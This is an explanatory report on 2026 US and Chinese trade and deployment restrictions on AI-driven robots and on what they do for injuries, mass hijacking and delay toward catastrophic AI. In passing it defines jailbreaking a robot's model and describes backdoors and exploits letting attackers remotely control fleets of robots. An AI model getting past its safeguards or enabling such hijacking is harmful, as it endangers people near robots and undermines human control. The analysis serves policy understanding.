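# Export and deployment restrictions on AI-driven robots: what they can and cannot do for safety

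## What robot restrictions cover and what "safety" can mean

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a walking robot or a driverless car. In 2026 the United States and China both restricted trade in such machines. On 28 July the US Federal Communications Commission added new foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List, citing national security risks in its fact sheet (FCC, 2026). Equipment on the list cannot receive the authorisation that most electronic devices need before sale. On 30 November two Chinese agencies announced that exports of certain legged robots, their joints and their software will require a licence from 29 December, according to Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (2026).

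Both governments justify their rules on national security grounds. Others argue that restricting robots would also reduce injuries, lower the risk of someone taking over many robots at once, and slow progress toward AI systems capable of catastrophe. These benefits are separate, and whether a rule provides any of them depends on which part of a robot it restricts and at what stage between the factory and the workplace it applies.

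### The parts of an AI-driven robot

*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) divides a robot into actuators, sensors, control systems, structural materials, a power source and real-time computing. A humanoid, which has two legs and usually two arms, contains all of these. Actuators move the robot. In legged robots they are often integrated joints, which combine a motor, gearing, a position sensor and electronics in one unit. UA.News' *China to restrict robot exports from December 29* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports Morgan Stanley researchers' figures for the actuators in one humanoid in 2025: about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers and an average of $58,000 from suppliers elsewhere. A restriction on joints alone could therefore raise the cost of a robot that an American company designs and assembles in the United States.

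Sensors supply camera images, touch measurements and readings of the robot's posture. A battery lets the robot work without a cable, but only for a short time, which is one reason few households own a humanoid. The onboard computer has to respond within a fixed time, because a stop command that comes half a second late can fail to protect a person in front of the arm.

The robot control model is the newer element. This is the trained AI model that turns camera images, other sensor data and instructions into movements. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe a design called the vision-language-action model, which treats movement much as a chatbot treats text: the model predicts the next item in a sequence that mixes images and words, and some of those items are motor commands. Many older industrial robots have good motors and sensors but nothing comparable to this. (Perlo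 and colleagues concede that "embodied AI" is in part a marketing term, which serves to set recent products apart from decades of robotics.)

A network link lets the robot's maker send software updates, a remote operator take control, and the developer receive recordings.

Training data largely determines what a control model can do, though it never appears on a parts list. Stanford University's review compares the 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) used to train one of Meta's Llama language models with the roughly one million episodes in the largest robot collection, where an episode is the full record of one attempt at one task. Tokens and episodes are not equivalent units, but robot data is still scarce. Developers of humanoids get much of their data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot while it records. Simulation is cheaper but less realistic, and models trained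 only in simulation often perform poorly in a real room. A laboratory robot therefore also produces training data, so a rule that keeps it out of the laboratory may slow the development of software as well as hardware.

### Where each restriction takes hold

Suppose a company in Hangzhou builds a humanoid robot for a warehouse in Ohio, using joints from a nearby supplier. Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country. They do not apply when the supplier delivers the joints, because nothing has crossed a border. They would apply at that point if the factory were in Texas and the joints were controlled. The maker may need a licence to ship the finished robot out of China, and may also need one whenever it sends the robot's software or design knowledge abroad. The hardware entry in the Chinese notice does not cover two-legged robots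 that cannot be combined into a controlled machine, but the software and technology entries cover all types of legged robot. The robot may therefore need no licence while the program for training it does.

On the American side, the robot faces an import bar, which keeps a product from being imported or sold. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2026) notes that the US listing depends on where a robot is made, not on the producer's nationality, so an American company that builds its robots abroad faces the same obstacle as a Chinese one. The bar also applies model by model, so the Ohio warehouse can still buy a design that the FCC authorised before 28 July.

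A government purchasing ban applies one step later, to the buyer. In March 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer put forward the American Security Robotics Act. Reuters' *Lawmakers Push Bill to Ban Government Use of Chinese Robots* (2026) reports that it would stop the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by adversaries such as China. The bill also covers contractors and federal grants, but not consumers or private companies, according to Fox News' *US targets Chinese robots over security fears*. In July the House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a narrower clause on humanoids. VietTimes' *Hạ viện Mỹ thông qua dự luật cấm quân đội sử dụng* reports that it would keep the Defense Department from buying, leasing or operating those linked to China, Russia or Iran. Both bills would apply to the Ohio warehouse if it belonged to the Army, but neither would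 if it belonged to a retailer. The import bar has the opposite gap, since the FCC states that its action does not affect purchases or use by the federal government.

A deployment rule limits where, how or by whom a robot may be operated, whatever its origin. It might require a fence, a maximum speed near people, a trained supervisor or a test certificate. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification. A deployment rule can also apply to the installed base, the robots already sold and in use when a restriction begins. Export controls and import bars do not remove these robots from use. A purchasing ban can cover some of them if it also forbids operation, as the Senate bill would. The bill would give agencies a year before the ban on operation took effect.

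### Three outcomes, three units

"Safety" in this debate covers at least three outcomes, and no common unit joins them.

Local injury is harm to people near a particular robot, from a collision, crushing, a fall or a malfunction. Perlo and colleagues attribute such accidents to badly specified goals, hardware failures and lack of understanding, and give the example of a humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table. The natural measure is injuries per robot-hour, or injuries divided by the total hours that all the robots have run. A count of injuries alone is misleading because a rule that halves the number of robots will cut injuries by about half without making the remaining robots any safer. The people who take over the lifting will also have accidents.

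Mass hijacking is a deliberate, remote attack on many robots at once, and its scale is measured by the number of robots an attacker can reach through one flaw. If 5,000 robots take updates from a single server and a thief obtains the server's key, that number is 5,000. It measures how many robots a successful attack could reach, not how likely the attack is to succeed. This measure also separates mass hijacking from jailbreaking, in which a user words an instruction to get past a model's safeguards. Jailbreaking can make a robot do serious harm, but an attacker who has to talk to each robot in person can control only one at a time.

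Delay concerns a catastrophic threshold, a level of capability at which an AI system, or people using it, could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Delay is the extra time before someone reaches the threshold, compared with what would have happened without the restriction:

delay = date with the restriction − date without it

Delay is measured in months. If the threshold would have been reached in January 2032 and a restriction moves it to April, the delay is three months. Only one of the two dates will actually occur, so every estimate of the delay depends on a model of the other. The delay can be zero if the threshold does not depend on robots, or negative if a restriction provokes a rival into spending more. Robots are most directly relevant to what the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain themselves and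 grow in number without human labour.

A rule can improve one of the three outcomes without changing the other two. In an invented example, a warehouse runs 200 humanoids for 2,000 hours each in a year, a total of 400,000 robot-hours, and records eight injuries, or 2 per 100,000 robot-hours. The regulator then orders every robot to halt when a person comes within two metres. The next year, the warehouse logs the same hours and two injuries, so the rate falls to 0.5. All 200 robots still take their updates from one server, so a flaw in that server still exposes all of them. The developer still receives its recordings and trains the next control model on schedule, so the delay is zero months.

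### The market in late 2026

The number of robots in use matters for all three outcomes, but it is uncertain. The newest count is from the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家. *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) puts worldwide humanoid shipments at more than 16,000 in the third quarter and more than 38,000 in the first nine months of the year. For the first half alone, Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives just over 22,000. The research firm IDC's estimate is nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global's is 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

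A Chinese industry committee claims far more shipments, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026). Its figure for six months is higher than Counterpoint's for nine. The two may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Counterpoint's account of the market, for example, discusses a two-armed, wheeled robot from the Chinese maker Galbot. The three research firms' figures are close enough to one another to be usable, but the committee's count is best left aside until someone explains the gap.

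By any of these counts, humanoids are still a small industry. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, compares the 12,800 humanoids that China produced in 2025 with 556,000 industrial robots.

China's share of humanoid shipments depends on what one counts. *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market* (Liu, CNN) reports that Chinese companies made about 90% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts their share at 97% for the first three quarters of 2026. *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) gives a much lower figure, 77.9%, but attributes it to IDC, which is also the source of Koetsier's 95%. The two IDC figures could both be right if Chinese companies made 95% of the humanoids shipped and 77.9% of all shipments stayed in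 China. This is an inference, but Counterpoint's data for 2025 are similar, with China accounting for more than 80% of the humanoids installed (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). If it holds, roughly 4,000 Chinese-made humanoids went abroad in six months, and these are the machines that a trade restriction on either side could affect.

Prices are hard to establish. Stanford University's review gives average selling prices as high as $200,000 for 2024. Sales in 2026 lean towards smaller models such as Unitree's G1 and Agibot's X series, so the typical buyer probably pays much less.

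Most of these robots do not yet do ordinary work. In Counterpoint's figures for the first half of 2026, entertainment, performance, research and data production together accounted for more than 60% of shipments, service and guidance for about 19%, manufacturing for 13% and warehousing for 5%. Smart Analytics Global instead puts "industrial and commercial" uses above 70%, perhaps only because it counts robots hired out for performances as commercial. By the third quarter, most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. One reason is that humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people, according to an estimate cited by MERICS.

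Liu reports that the United States was the largest foreign destination for Chinese humanoids in 2025, and Semafor describes Chinese robots there as used almost solely for entertainment and research. An import ban that begins in 2026 therefore affects those uses first. Any effect on injuries in American factories would mostly come later, since few of these robots work in factories yet.

### The parties

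Security officials make the case for the American bar in a determination that the FCC published in *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). They warn that hostile actors could use networked robots to watch Americans or "remotely commandeer" the machines, and they treat dependence on foreign supply as a danger in itself. In IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026), members of Congress from both parties also accuse Beijing of repeating the strategy that won it the world market for drones.

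American robot makers lobbied for action for months, according to Semafor, and they have an interest in the result. A Counterpoint analyst told Liu that Tesla, Figure and Boston Dynamics would "greatly benefit". Researchers who use imported robots stand to lose. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) reports that American software developers rely heavily on Chinese-made machines in their embodied AI work.

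The Chinese government condemned the American ban as protectionism that abuses the idea of national security. Four months later, it cited national security to justify its own licences, saying that legged robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

People concerned with AI catastrophe want more time for safety research and regulation before AI reaches a catastrophic threshold. A robot's country of origin matters to them only insofar as it affects when that happens. They cannot rely on the official justifications, because neither government gives slower AI progress as a reason for its rule. The US determination cites supply chains and cybersecurity, and the Chinese ministry cites military use and non-proliferation.

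## The United States bar on new foreign-made robots

The American bar on foreign-made robots is based on the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, a telecommunications law under which the FCC keeps the Covered List. For the first few years, the list covered only the products of named companies such as Huawei and Hikvision, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). Since December 2025, the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made goods, regardless of manufacturer. It added drones first, then home routers, and on 28 July 2026 mobile robots and the power inverters that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

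### From a security finding to a closed market

The White House convened officials from several agencies, including national security agencies, and on 27 July they sent the FCC a written determination that foreign-made mobile robots pose an unacceptable risk. The FCC cannot list equipment on its own initiative. In a public notice the next day (DA 26-786), the FCC (2026) concluded that the law required it to list the robots, and it adopted the officials' definitions.

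The listing takes effect through equipment authorisation, which is usually a routine technical check, according to Emerson Alden in *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*. Alden is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bar. Every applicant must certify that its product is not on the list. The maker of a new Chinese humanoid cannot truthfully do so, so the robot gets no authorisation and nobody may sell it, even if no one has found a fault in that particular robot.

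The bar took effect immediately, so even a robot already built and in stock on 28 July is barred if it had not yet been authorised. It applies to every foreign country, including allies. An analysis by the law firm Sidley, *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), treats a Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles as the closest precedent, but that rule targets links to China or Russia and phases in by model year.

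### Which machines count

Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* sets out the whole definition. An "advanced robotic device" is a mechanical mobile device that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, whether on commands, in response to sensor data, or both.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), counting any ground station or docking station.
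- It has a sensor that can perceive its surroundings.
- It has a network connection, wired or wireless, capable of at least 200 kilobits per second in either direction.
- It depends on software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its autonomous movement, perception, data collection or remote operation. Firmware and the weights of AI models count as software.

Six kinds of machine fall outside the definition: connected vehicles of any weight, vehicles that run only on rails, uncrewed aircraft, uncrewed underwater vehicles, medical devices (from surgical robots to powered wheelchairs), and fixed robots such as the arms on a car assembly line. Fixed arms are the traditional industrial robot, so the bar probably does not cover most robots in American factories.

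The thresholds are low. Almost any Wi-Fi link exceeds 200 kilobits per second, and the FCC's guidance confirms that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are covered if they meet the definition, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The same article suggests that a guided vehicle in a warehouse might not be covered. Since July, however, Intel has needed a waiver for such vehicles in its factories, and two makers have obtained exemptions for theirs, which suggests that these vehicles are covered.

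Although the definition mentions model weights, Sidley points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. A new Chinese-built robot is barred whatever control model it runs, while an American-built robot that passes the origin test may run a model trained in Beijing.

### How American a robot has to be

A robot counts as foreign-produced unless it qualifies as a "domestic end product" under the Buy American standard, which the government wrote for its own purchasing. To qualify, it must be made in the United States, and American components must make up more than 65% of its total component cost. That threshold rises in 2029, but sources disagree on the new figure. Sidley, citing the regulation, and Mondaq give 75%, while the National Law Review, citing FCC guidance, gives 70%. A robot that qualifies needs no exemption, so even a Chinese company could comply by building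 its robots in the United States with enough American components.

The entry does not list components, so anyone may still import a joint or a battery on its own, but imported parts count toward the finished robot's foreign content. Foreign parts must stay below 35% of the total. If a humanoid built in Texas had $22,000 of Chinese actuators, Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025, and every other part were American, the American parts would have to cost more than about $40,900. At the 2029 threshold, they would have to cost more than $66,000.

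Parts from allied countries earn no credit either. If the same company switches from Chinese actuators to, say, Japanese ones at $58,000, the average price outside China, its American parts have to cost more than about $107,700. Moving orders from China to an ally therefore puts the company further from passing, even though security officials should welcome the move.

The Buy American rules waive the component test when the government buys ordinary commercial goods, and some lawyers think this waiver could also apply to the robot listing. If it did, a company could assemble commercial robots in America almost entirely from Chinese parts and sell them freely. Alden disagrees with these lawyers because the waiver applies only to "acquisitions," while the Covered List governs imports and sales. He wants the FCC to confirm his reading.

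### Exemptions through the Department of War

The only other way in for robots that fail the origin test is a "conditional approval", which the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, can grant to a device or a class of devices. An applicant must disclose its ownership, its supply chain and the origin of the robot's design and onboard software. It must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, with figures for new hiring, factory space and investment. Sidley reports that a company officer has to certify the application, that quarterly reports then track the company's progress on its plan, and that a company that loses its approval can never reapply. The department's decisions are final, and it will accept applications only until 1 January 2028.

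The department assesses whether a device is a security risk, but the determination describes the approvals as help for producers "while they work to onshore manufacturing". According to the National Law Review, this wording suggests that manufacturing commitments will count for more than a technical audit. An approval is therefore weak evidence that a robot is hard to hack, unless the department also publishes what it tested.

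The first approvals came within two months. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* records one on 9 September for Husqvarna, a Swedish maker of robotic lawn mowers, and one on 18 September for ANSCER Robotics, an Indian maker of robots that move goods around warehouses. The approvals have no end date and last as long as each company keeps to its production plan and its products pass updated vetting.

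By late October five more companies had joined them, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Four are American: Volley Automation, Vulcan Robotics, Haystack Robotics and Matic, which makes a robotic floor cleaner. The fifth, T-Robotics of South Korea, obtained approval for its entire class of automated guided vehicles. None of the seven companies is Chinese, and Steptoe describes none of their products as a humanoid or a quadruped. *FCC Adds Exemptions To Drone, Router, Robotics Bans* (Dreid, 2026) reported that the FCC had added more exemptions by 18 November.

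### What the bar leaves in place

The bar exempts federal purchases, robots already bought, and every model that the FCC authorised before 28 July. One such model is Unitree's G1, which Alden calls the dominant humanoid for research. An American robot that passes the origin test can be as strong, as fast and as closely connected to its maker's servers as any import.

Makers cannot change the hardware of older models, however, because each robot sold must be identical to the one that the FCC authorised. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* explains that a 2025 rule change, applied mechanically, would also have blocked software updates, even security patches, once robots were on the list. The FCC suspended that rule on the day of the listing. Under the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026),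 authorised robots may receive software and firmware updates that mitigate harm to American consumers until at least 1 January 2029.

Officials worry that a foreign maker could misuse its network link to a robot, but the same link delivers the patches that keep other attackers out. The FCC's waiver keeps the link open. This is probably right for robots already in use, but the risk the officials described remains in every one of them.

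Hardware changes need individual permission. On 22 October the FCC granted its first such waiver for robots, giving Intel one year to make certain changes to the guided vehicles in its factories. According to Legal 500, earlier waivers for other products let makers swap components in goods still in production, whereas Intel may alter machines already in use. The FCC kept the nature of the changes confidential, so other companies have little idea what it will allow.

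Under a separate research allowance, a company or laboratory may import up to 4,000 units of each model for genuine testing, evaluation or product development, according to Alden. That is roughly the number of Chinese-made humanoids exported worldwide in the first half of 2026, on the estimate in the previous section, so the limit restricts almost nobody. The FCC has proposed cutting it to 40. A university group could still study a new Chinese humanoid under that limit, but a developer that wanted several hundred to record training data would need special permission.

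### The stated reasons and the three safety outcomes

In the determination, officials find two unacceptable risks. One is a supply chain vulnerability that could disrupt the economy and national security. The other is a cybersecurity risk to critical infrastructure "and thus the safety and security of U.S. persons", as quoted by the FCC. Officials mention physical safety only as a consequence of a cyberattack.

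Of the three outcomes, the determination clearly addresses only mass hijacking. Its evidence includes three incidents, which the National Law Review summarises. In April 2025 a report identified a possible pre-installed backdoor in foreign-made robot dogs that gave remote access to their cameras and full control of their movements. An exploit published in September 2025, which reportedly affected Unitree robots, let an attacker take over one robot and scan for others nearby. In early 2026 a vulnerability in thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000, let outsiders watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and read maps of their owners' homes.

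These incidents support a rule based on origin to different degrees. The risk of a planted backdoor depends on who the manufacturer is, so barring that manufacturer's new models addresses it directly. But a company in any country can make a programming mistake, and the listing would not stop an American company from selling 7,000 robots with the same security hole as the household robots. The bar also classifies robots by where they are made, which is only loosely related to who controls their software.

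Surveillance does not fall under any of the three outcomes. A vacuum cleaner that sends a floor plan to a foreign intelligence service does damage, but it does not injure anyone or bring any catastrophic capability closer. Supply dependence is also separate, except where it overlaps with hijacking. Alden mentions a manufacturer withholding updates or switching off its robots from abroad. A sudden halt across many workplaces could hurt people.

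Neither of the two risks concerns ordinary accidents. The listing sets no speed limit, braking distance or fall test, and an American robot that replaces an import need not be any safer in these respects. The bar may also make some accidents harder to prevent. If a company discovers that the joints in its older foreign model seize when they overheat, the company can send a software patch that limits their speed, but it cannot fit a better joint without a waiver.

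The officials behind the bar want more and better robots, provided that Americans make them. Sidley notes that their determination opens with the administration's AI Action Plan, which treats robotics as a next-generation technology essential to national security. Engadget's *The US is banning foreign-made humanoid robots and power inverters* quotes officials calling a secure domestic supply chain vital, in a passage on the country's growing dependence on robots for manufacturing and "US military dominance". Any slowdown in AI would be a side effect that they would regret, and if the policy succeeds, capable American robots could arrive sooner.

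### Purchasing bans and the October proclamation

The FCC's listing does not restrict federal buyers, so Congress has taken up federal purchasing in the American Security Robotics Act and the House defence bill, H.R. 8800. Section 163 of the defence bill covers humanoid robots, and Cleary's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) discusses it alongside the FCC's action. The section will bind the Pentagon only if the final act includes it.

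Both bills restrict robots based on their connection to particular countries. Neither would restrict a Swedish robot, which needs an exemption from the FCC. But the House clause might keep a Chinese-owned company's humanoid off an army base even if it was built in Ohio from American parts, which would satisfy the FCC. The bills would also apply to older models such as the G1, which the FCC's listing does not cover.

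The administration has also turned to trade policy. Bloomberg Law's *US Eyes Robots and Medical Gear in Tariff Probes* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department began investigating in September 2025 whether imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. A presidential proclamation followed on 28 October 2026, but it imposes no tariff. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) reports that the president told the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative to negotiate over imports of robots and their components, and that he may later consider "imposing or modifying tariffs, duties, quotas, and fees". He also suggested possible incentives for American production.

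If tariffs do come, they could cover components and factory machinery, which the FCC's listing does not. Anyone can now import a robot joint freely. Factory machinery matters more for injuries because people already work beside it. A tariff would raise the price of a machine without making it safer, and some factories would keep old equipment for longer.

Steptoe sees a link between the trade talks and the exemptions. A 13 August proclamation on drones lets the Commerce Department consider a company's conditional approval when deciding on tariff relief, and a robot tariff could work the same way. Promising an American factory could then help a foreign maker get both conditional approval and tariff relief.

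### The case for the bar and the objections to it

The best argument for acting in 2026 is that the Covered List does not remove robots already in use, so it does the most good before they become widespread. Alden argues that stopping imports now costs far less than replacing millions of machines later. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies says much the same in the FCC's *What They Are Saying* (2026), a collection of supportive statements. The argument is reasonable for humanoids, since Counterpoint counted only about 38,000 worldwide in the first nine months of 2026. It is weaker for robot vacuums, because many households already own one, and Consumer Reports notes that the dominant makers, including Roborock, Ecovacs and Dreame, are Chinese.

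Supporters also openly make an industrial case. Evan Beard, who runs the American company Standard Bots, told the FCC that subsidised foreign robots would not be allowed to dominate the market "as they did solar". Brendan Schulman of Boston Dynamics praised a policy "in support of the domestic robotics industry and national security". Both companies stand to gain, and the FCC picked the statements, so they show little more than who is pleased. Alden makes a more substantial argument. He says that Unitree sells the only humanoids on the market with an open development platform, and that no American company can rationally invest in a cheap rival while competing with Chinese subsidies, low wages and Shenzhen's dense supplier network. He argues that closing the market to new Chinese models would create the demand for an "American Unitree".

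Alden reports a backlash from prominent researchers, investors and commentators, most of whom feared for research that relies on Unitree's machines. He replies that these fears are unfounded, because the G1 remains on sale and laboratories can import new models under the research allowance. He describes the late-2026 rules correctly, but he also calls the allowance "far too lenient" and supports the proposed cut to 40 units, which would make his reassurance much weaker.

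Alden's reply also weakens the industrial argument. He accepts that researchers account for most American demand for foreign humanoids, and that the listing will therefore barely affect demand for Unitree's next generation. If so, most of the market that the bar protects for an American rival does not exist yet. The bar might still encourage investors who expect warehouses and shops to buy humanoids in a few years, but it will do little for a start-up that has to sell robots in 2027.

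Critics say that the domestic component industry is too small for most American manufacturers that depend on foreign parts to reach 65%. Alden concedes that the test may be very difficult to meet in the short run. He wants the Department of War to publish clear criteria for approving companies that assemble in America, buy from secure allied suppliers and have a credible plan to switch to domestic parts. Four of the first seven approvals went to American companies, which suggests that the origin test does catch domestic firms but that the department is willing to let them through. Applicants still face the cost of the paperwork and the uncertainty of a discretionary decision, which weigh more on small companies than on large ones.

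The effect on household buyers should build slowly. According to FindLaw, people who own robot vacuums can keep them, and the models now in shops are already authorised. Prices are more likely to change when manufacturers want to replace those models, because each replacement will need an exemption or have to be made in the United States.

Chen (2026) reports in *FCC robot restrictions cast uncertainty over Unitree and China's consumer robotics exports* that Chinese companies were still working out the consequences in early August. China's government has called the listing protectionist, and the formal reply is that it applies to every foreign country. But Morrison Foerster notes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* that most people understand the target to be Chinese technology.

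Beijing's charge is partly right. Officials ask applicants how many square feet of factory they intend to build, which they would have little reason to do if the rule served security alone. Alden takes the rule's worldwide scope as a sign that the Department of War had industrial policy in mind. But the hacking incidents are real, and a government can have both motives. Together, these motives explain why a rule that officials defend by citing a backdoor in robot dogs also stopped a Swedish lawn mower, and why the mower was allowed in after its maker submitted a plan to produce in America.

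## Export licences for robots, joints, software and chips

China restricts the same trade through export licences, which also cover parts and know-how that the American robot listing does not. The FCC's earlier drone listing did include key components, as 蒋, 熊 and 叶 note in *准入式贸易管控* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce and customs administration issued the licensing rule as Announcement No. 63 of 2026, and IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026) reprints the full text. The rule adds the controlled items to China's dual-use list, which covers goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

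### Which robots need a licence

The announcement sets separate thresholds for robots that walk on feet and for wheel-legged robots, which have wheels at the ends of their legs.

| Property | Robot on feet | Wheel-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 80 kg or more under rated load with batteries, or 65 kg or more without batteries | Same |
| Stable operation | At 55 °C or hotter, or at −30 °C or colder | Same |
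| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Maximum range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Longest jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Highest obstacle | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

The Chinese text covers robots with "any" (任一) of the listed characteristics, and both Global Times (2026) and AP's *What to know as China tightens export controls on advanced robots* read it that way. Other coverage puts the weight limit first, which can mislead. For example, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) says that Unitree's R1 humanoid, at under 30 kg, is far below the limit. But the R1 falls outside the robot entry only because of an exclusion for two-legged robots that cannot be combined into a controlled machine. A robot dog of the same weight doesn't qualify for that exclusion, so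 it falls outside the entry only if it has none of the seven listed characteristics.

Because of this exclusion, The Straits Times was wrong to present the rule as a curb on humanoid exports. The rule also doesn't cover robots that roll on an ordinary wheeled base, since the announcement defines a legged robot as one that uses at least one leg to move.

Unitree's B2, a robot dog for industrial sites, needs a licence because of its speed, even though it weighs less than 80 kg. Unitree advertises a top speed above 6 metres per second (21.6 km/h) and a weight of about 60 kg with the battery. The B2 may also exceed the weight limit, because the limit in the announcement applies to weight "under rated load" and Unitree advertises that the B2 can walk while carrying more than 40 kg. If officials count that load, the total is about 100 kg. In *出口管制来了，宇树们的海外生意还好做吗？*, a report for the Chinese business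 site Huxiu, 易 (2026) also judges that the B2 and the related A2 may meet the criteria.

The smaller Go2 is harder to classify. It weighs about 15 kg, and Unitree gives a normal top speed of 3.7 metres per second (13 km/h) and a maximum obstacle height of about 16 cm, all well under the limits. But it has Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, which use radio, and the announcement does not define the word 电台. In ordinary Chinese it means a radio set or station, such as a ship or an army unit might use, not any device that sends radio waves. The structure of the rule supports this narrower meaning, because if Wi-Fi counted, almost every robot dog on the market would need a licence and the other six tests would be nearly pointless. American officials avoided this problem by naming Bluetooth, Wi-Fi, cellular and satellite links in the FCC's definition, which Mondaq's *FCC先进机器人设备合规监管的近期热点问题观察* quotes.

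The Go2 is therefore probably exempt on this point, but a small robot with a long-range data radio would not be. It is unclear whether a robot with a mobile-phone modem would be exempt, so exporters will need guidance from the ministry. The Go2's maker would also have to check whether it can jump 60 cm, which is not far for a robot dog. Subject to such checks, 易 expects little direct effect on small quadrupeds for homes, shows and classrooms.

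The affected market is modest. 易 cites Counterpoint's count of nearly 35,000 quadrupeds shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Chinese companies made more than 90% of the total, and about 40% of it, or roughly 14,000 robots, went to industrial uses, including in China. Unitree earned 43.65% of its main revenue abroad in 2025, and its shares fell by 8% the day after the announcement. But Morgan Stanley estimates that industrial quadrupeds bring in only about a tenth of its 2026 revenue. Smaller rivals such as Deep Robotics (云深处) have more to lose. Deep Robotics sells mainly to power companies and fire services, at an average of 287,500 yuan for its main series, and its overseas revenue grew by about 500% in 2025.

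A licence costs nothing, and guidance from Beijing's city authorities gives the ministry 45 working days to decide, not counting some special reviews. Exporters have to establish who will use the robot and for what, which has little to do with injuries. Weight and speed affect how hard a robot hits someone, so the thresholds happen to cover some of the more dangerous robots, but nobody in the licensing process has to test how quickly a robot stops. A company that cannot get a licence may still sell the same robot to a factory in China.

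### Joints and the cost of building elsewhere

An integrated joint needs an export licence only if its maximum torque exceeds 200 newton-metres, its torque exceeds 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight, and its maker designed it specially for a robot that is itself subject to export controls. Torque is turning force, and holding a 20 kg weight at the end of a horizontal one-metre arm takes about 200 newton-metres. A joint that delivers 300 newton-metres and weighs 2.5 kg reaches 120 newton-metres per kilogram, so it meets both numerical tests. If it weighed 3.2 kg, it would reach only 94 and would not need a licence.

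The design condition matters most to American humanoid companies. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a warning from Ars Technica that the joint controls are the most worrying part of the rule for these companies, because Tesla is trying to build its Optimus humanoid with many Chinese components. But Optimus has two legs and would fall outside the robot entry, so a joint specially designed for it appears to fall outside the joint entry, however strong the joint is. A joint designed for a controlled robot dog would still need a licence, even if a humanoid company ordered it. The announcement does not make clear whether a joint designed for both would need one.

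Restricting exports of parts would still limit how many robots other countries can build more than restricting exports of finished robots. According to KrASIA's *US robot curbs lay bare industry's dependence on Chinese parts*, actuators typically make up 40 to 60% of a humanoid's hardware cost. Morgan Stanley estimates that the Chinese actuators for one humanoid cost $22,000, which implies a total hardware cost of about $37,000 to $55,000. Actuators from elsewhere would cost an estimated $58,000 on average, raising the total by $36,000, or roughly 65 to 98%. Losing access to Chinese actuators could therefore nearly double hardware costs for a company that assembles its own humanoids, though it would lose nothing if China stopped exporting finished ones.

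This calculation is rough because the published figures omit order sizes and joint strength, and because suppliers outside China would probably charge less if they received large orders. For now, the estimate mainly indicates how much damage Beijing could do by widening the entry for joints to humanoids.

A 2024 regulation also allows the ministry to control goods made outside China if they contain certain Chinese items or depend on certain Chinese technology. Mondaq's *产品与技术监管"双管齐下"，中国稀土出口管制新规发布* (2025) explains that the ministry first used this power in October 2025, for rare earths, and set the threshold at 0.1% of a product's value. The robot announcement contains no such clause, so a company that has legally imported Chinese joints into Vietnam can build them into a robot and sell it anywhere without further approval from Beijing.

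### Software and know-how

The software and technology entries are much broader than the hardware ones. They have no performance thresholds and apply to items specially designed for all types of legged robot, including humanoids. Four kinds of software need a licence:

- robot operating systems
- virtual simulation systems
- platforms that share work between the cloud, local computers and the robot
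- systems for collecting data and training models

The ten technologies are robotic arm design, dexterous hands, intelligent compliant joints, multimodal sensors, combining data from several kinds of sensor, motion and task control, task decision-making, human-machine interaction, positioning and navigation, and multi-robot coordination. A Chinese company can therefore export a finished humanoid hand without a licence under this announcement, but it needs one to export the specialised knowledge of how to design the hand.

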